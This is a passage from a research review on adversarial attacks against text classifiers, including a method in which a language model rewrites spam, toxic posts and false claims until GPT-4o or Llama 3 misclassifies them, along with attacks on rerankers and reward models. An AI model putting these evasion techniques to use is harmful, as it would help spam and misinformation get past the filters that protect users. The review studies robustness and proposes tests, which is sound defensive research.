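*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher transfer rates. In its attack, a language model explains why the target gave a text its label, turns the explanation into instructions, rewrites the text, and scores the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the label hasn't changed or the similarity is too low, it tries again, up to eight times.

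Researchers attacked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on four tasks, using spam from two collections, offensive tweets, toxic comments and false political statements. They then tested the successful texts on classifiers not used in the attack.

| Texts | Fooled GPT-4o | Of those, fooled another classifier | Fooled Llama 3 70B | Of those, fooled another classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 86.3% | 63.5% | 82.0% |
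| Other spam | 47.4% | 99.3% | 61.3% | 98.9% |
| Offensive tweets | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 68.5% | 86.0% | 90.9% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 72.0% | 100% | 100% |

The transfer rates cover only texts that had already fooled the first model. Someone who attacked GPT-4o with fresh texts would get roughly half of them past both classifiers, or nearly all for offensive tweets. The second spam classifier also misclassified about 10% of unaltered messages, so not every spam message that got through is evidence of transfer.

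A change in the correct label explains the perfect score on offensive tweets more simply than a shared weakness does. The instructions told the language model to remove the offensive language. In the published example, a tweet that insulted a person and rated them out of ten became a tweet that only gave the rating. Any classifier that accepts the new tweet is probably right, so good classifiers will all appear to fail when they are scored against the original label.

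Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that many rewrites were less aggressive than the originals. Some of the political rewrites also changed the facts. One changed a claim that a member of Congress was responsible for a federal loan guarantee into a claim that the member had supported it, which a fact-checker would have to investigate separately. The similarity check may also have been especially lenient when Llama checked its own rewrites. When GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the similarity check, the attack's success rate against Llama on the political statements fell from 100% to 60.9%.

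The spam results are more convincing. One message told people to call a number about an "important customer service announcement". The rewrite asked them to call the same number about changes to their bill, which is still spam and arguably more dangerous. In other rewrites, the language model replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders, but a spammer could put them back. Nobody counted how many rewrites on each task kept their label, so the true transfer rates are unknown.

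### Resistance to one kind of attack

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests whether training against one kind of attack helps against others. Its models give each text a score instead of a label. A retriever finds passages that may answer a search query, a reranker puts those passages in order, and a reward model scores a chatbot's answers while the chatbot is in training.

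The researchers trained separate versions of each model against different attacks, then tried all the attacks on every version. The table gives success rates for the reranker, with the average number of editing steps in brackets. Each failed attack counts as 512 steps.

| Reranker trained against | Simple edits | Word swaps guided by the model's internal values | An unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
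| Nothing | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 23.0% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 0.2% |
| Several attacks together | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 0.3% |

The simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. These edits and the guided swaps succeed if an irrelevant passage comes first in the ranking. The unrelated sentence succeeds if adding it to a relevant passage raises the passage's score. The rates in the first two columns are high partly because the search tried up to 256 versions at each step.

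Training on simple edits more than doubled the number of steps an attacker needed and made guided word swaps harder, but it did not protect against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text almost eliminated the weakness to insertions but left the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. Reward models were a partial exception, because training on inserted text lowered the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 85.0%. Training on several attacks together gave good protection against both edits and insertions.

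Developers who train a fake-news detector on misspelled articles therefore have little reason to expect protection against malicious comments. But the inserted sentences were random, so the experiment can't show whether resistance to bad arguments would help against frightening stories. CogniDir's developers trained it on all three kinds of comment at once, so its main results don't settle this either. ARHOCD resisted an attack it hadn't been trained on, but that attack combined kinds of edit that its training had included.

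### Reusing a text on another task

CT-GAT, from 2023, was an early attack designed to transfer between tasks. Its developers trained a text generator on adversarial examples from several tasks, hoping it would learn changes that mislead classifiers in general.

*Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes CEMA, an attack on systems that perform several tasks on the same text, such as classifying and translating it. CEMA trains a stand-in classifier, alters the text in several ways and submits the version that works best on the stand-in. Wang and colleagues report significant success with as few as 100 queries on systems with up to six tasks, including summarising text and generating images from it.

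This is good evidence that one altered text can disturb very different models. An odd word could plausibly do so by changing the numbers that any model computes from the text. However, a bad translation isn't the same as a wrong label, and most texts are a fair test of only one classifier. The report that the town's tap water passed its safety tests isn't spam, so a spam filter is right to let it through. An attacker could reuse a text only if both filters should block it, as they should a false and frightening advertisement for a water purifier. For most pairs of tasks, an attacker would have to reuse the method instead of the text.

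### The argument for transfer between tasks

Somebody who expects a method to carry over from fake news to another task could argue as follows:

1. The method can be applied to the texts of the new task.
2. It leaves their correct labels unchanged.
3. The new classifier relies on the feature that the method alters.
4. Therefore, the method will mislead the new classifier.

For an attack to carry over to another classifier, that classifier must rely on the altered feature strongly enough for the label to change, and the change must push the score in the direction the attacker wants. When digits replaced letters in one message, Hummel and colleagues' spam filter reacted in the opposite way to what a spammer would want.

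Surface errors are easy to apply to other tasks, since any text can contain a typing mistake. Malicious comments, which researchers have tested on fake news, are harder to apply because a private message or a hotel review usually has no comments under it. The attacker would have to put the flawed reasoning or emotional narrative into the text itself. A comment doesn't change the article's correct label, but adding the same words to the text might, so someone has to check that the label still holds.

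Whether they change it depends on the task:

| Task | Surface errors | Flawed reasoning | Emotional narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Label stays if the offer is readable | Label stays if the message still advertises | Label stays if the message still advertises |
| Hate speech | Label stays if the insult is readable | Label may change if the argument blames a group | Label may change if hostility to a group appears or disappears |
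| Sentiment | Label stays if the opinion is readable | Label may change if the argument praises or complains | Label often changes |
| Fact-checking | Label stays unless a name or number changes | Label stays if the claim survives | Label stays if the claim survives |

Adding anger to the hotel review "The room was clean" might give "The room was clean, but I'm furious about the price." The second review is more negative, so a sentiment classifier that changes its label is correct. Adding emotion doesn't always make a review more negative. "I cried all the way through this wonderful film" is sad but still clearly positive.

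An attack needs a feature that affects the classifier's output but has no bearing on the right answer. Fear in a news report can be such a feature, because a frightening report may be true or false. Sentiment classifiers depend heavily on emotional words, but the correct label depends on many of the same words, so anger in a review usually isn't such a feature.

Propaganda detection raises the same problem for flawed reasoning and emotional narratives. Przybyła and colleagues used a dataset that lists common fallacies and appeals to emotion as propaganda techniques, so adding or removing either can change whether a sentence is propaganda.

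Different classifiers most plausibly rely on the same feature in the case of surface errors, because every classifier has to turn characters into numbers. TextBugger's misspellings and word swaps worked on both film reviews and toxic comments. But the edits have to be well chosen. Sultana and colleagues also tried an older attack in which a language model adds typing errors, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without finding out what affects the target's output. It succeeded at most 1.2% of the time on each of their four tasks.

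The case for attacks carrying over to other tasks is weakest for flawed reasoning, because learning whether arguments are sound would help a spam filter or a sentiment classifier even less than it would help a fake-news classifier.

### One method on four tasks

The tests by Przybyła and colleagues show how much the same method's success can vary between tasks. Their BODEGA benchmark covers four:

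- Hyperpartisan news: the classifier reads a whole article and judges whether it comes from a strongly biased publisher.
- Propaganda: it judges whether a single sentence uses a propaganda technique.
- Fact-checking: it compares a one-sentence claim with evidence from Wikipedia.
- Rumours: it reads a Twitter post and the replies, and judges whether the thread started with information from an unreliable source.

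The table compares an attack that swaps words (BERT-ATTACK) with one that changes characters (DeepWordBug). The figures are averages over four classifiers, and an attack succeeds if it changes the label in either direction.

| Task | Word swaps: success | Word swaps: queries | Character edits: success | Character edits: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 90% | 910 | 33% | 391 |
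| Fact-checking | 83% | 153 | 31% | 54 |
| Propaganda | 72% | 76 | 26% | 27 |
| Rumours | 62% | 860 | 19% | 236 |

Both methods worked on every task, and the order of difficulty was the same for both. Text length largely explains the number of queries, since articles and threads contain many more words to try than single sentences. It doesn't explain success, because the easiest and hardest tasks both have long texts. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that a rumour thread is hard to attack because each of its many posts can be a separate clue to credibility. Twitter's irregular language may also be difficult for a method that uses a language model trained on well-formed text.

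The order of the tasks changes in BODEGA's targeted tests, where the attacker tries to make non-credible texts pass as credible. Averaged over the four classifiers, the best BODEGA score for rumours rises from 0.26 in the untargeted tests to 0.47. For propaganda it rises from 0.50 to 0.56, which makes propaganda the easiest of the four tasks to attack. Only about 30% of the texts in the rumour and propaganda collections are non-credible, compared with half in the other two. Classifiers may therefore lean towards "credible" on these two tasks, so that small changes are enough to get a non-credible text labelled credible. If so, some of the difference between tasks comes from the mix of labels in the training data rather than the subject.

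Przybyła and colleagues also read the 20 highest-scoring word-swap attacks on each task, all against BiLSTM, the weakest classifier. Large changes of meaning invalidated eight of the rumour attacks, five of the fact-checking attacks, one of the news attacks and none of the propaganda attacks. These attacks had the highest automatic scores, so the full set probably contains more failures.

The successful attacks also made different kinds of changes in each task. On propaganda, half of the 20 used true synonyms, such as "houses" for "homes". On fact-checking, eight changed only punctuation or individual characters. On news, 13 changed the meaning of a few unimportant sentences, while the rest of the article still conveyed the message. The same search procedure worked across tasks, but because the changes that succeeded were different, this is poor evidence that the four classifiers shared a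 weakness.

The same goes for the attack by Sultana and colleagues, which begins by seeking an explanation for the target classifier's label. That explanation might involve a free offer in spam or swearing in a toxic comment. The attack is general because it adapts to each text. BeamAttack and TREPAT also start a new search for every text.

### Cues that change direction

Classifiers trained on different data may rely on different features, even for the same task. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) examined this for deception detection. They collected 2,803 texts in German and English in which people argued for statements such as "eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion". An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement, whether or not the statement was true.

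The researchers then measured how well common cues, such as text length, pronouns and emotional words, matched the labels. They did the same for four older English collections of honest and dishonest opinions, single statements and personal plans.

No cue had a statistically significant correlation with deception in the new texts. Some did in the older collections, but the correlations were never much stronger than 0.3, and the useful cues differed between collections. A standard measure of how authentic the wording sounds even changed direction. It was higher for honest texts in the two collections of opinions, but higher for deceptive ones in the collections of statements and plans.

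An attacker might learn to make lies sound more authentic by practising on a classifier trained on opinions. The same change could make lies easier to catch for a classifier trained on plans, even though that classifier relies on the feature the attacker altered.

Velutharambath and colleagues didn't attack any classifiers, so this is a prediction from their results. A classifier can also combine many weak cues and need not use each one as a simple correlation suggests. Their own classifiers still support the general point. A fine-tuned language model reached an F1 of nearly 0.8 on one collection of opinions, but similar models were close to chance on the new texts. The lie-detection classifier in Pfründer and colleagues' study also barely worked outside the personal stories it had trained on.

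Other tasks may be more stable. AdSent, trained on political news, still beat SheepDog on a collection that included satire and hoaxes. Spam detection may also be stable, since most spam has to include a request to call, click or buy. Spam filters would then share a feature that spammers can't remove without making the message useless.

### Testing the three categories on other tasks

Tong and colleagues tested their distorted facts, flawed arguments and emotional comments on fake news and rumours. Sultana and colleagues covered more tasks, but each of their rewrites could mix several kinds of change. Przybyła and colleagues sorted attacks by the size of the edit. So neither of these last two studies can show whether an emotional story would fool a spam filter more often than a bad argument would.

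A direct test could work like this:

1. Collect spam and ordinary messages, hateful and harmless posts, positive and negative reviews, and true and false claims. Keep the texts that several classifiers label correctly.
2. Write four versions of each text, with surface errors, flawed reasoning, an emotional narrative, or a plain rewording as a control. Keep the versions close in length.
3. Ask people who haven't seen the originals to label every version. Drop any version whose correct label has changed, and report how many each category lost.
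4. Submit each remaining version to the classifiers once, with no search for a better one.
5. Count the changed labels separately in each direction, and compare each category with the control.

Submitting each version only once matters because a search would adapt to each classifier and hide the differences between categories. To test whether the text itself transfers, researchers could also add one fixed sentence, such as "I'm so worried that I can't sleep", to items from all four tasks.

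The test would need about 485 texts per category on each task to have an 80% chance of detecting the 7.7-point gap that Tong and colleagues found between emotional comments and distorted facts. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and different texts for each category. Using the same texts for every category would probably reduce the number needed. With 100 texts per category, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more.

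If emotional narratives were the most effective attack on every task, developers could reasonably prioritize them when training any text classifier. If surface errors worked best on spam and emotional narratives on fact-checking, a training mix that works for fake news would focus on the wrong attacks for other tasks. The number of dropped versions would also be informative. For example, if adding emotion changed the correct label of most reviews, it would hardly be usable as an attack on sentiment classifiers, however often it changed their output.
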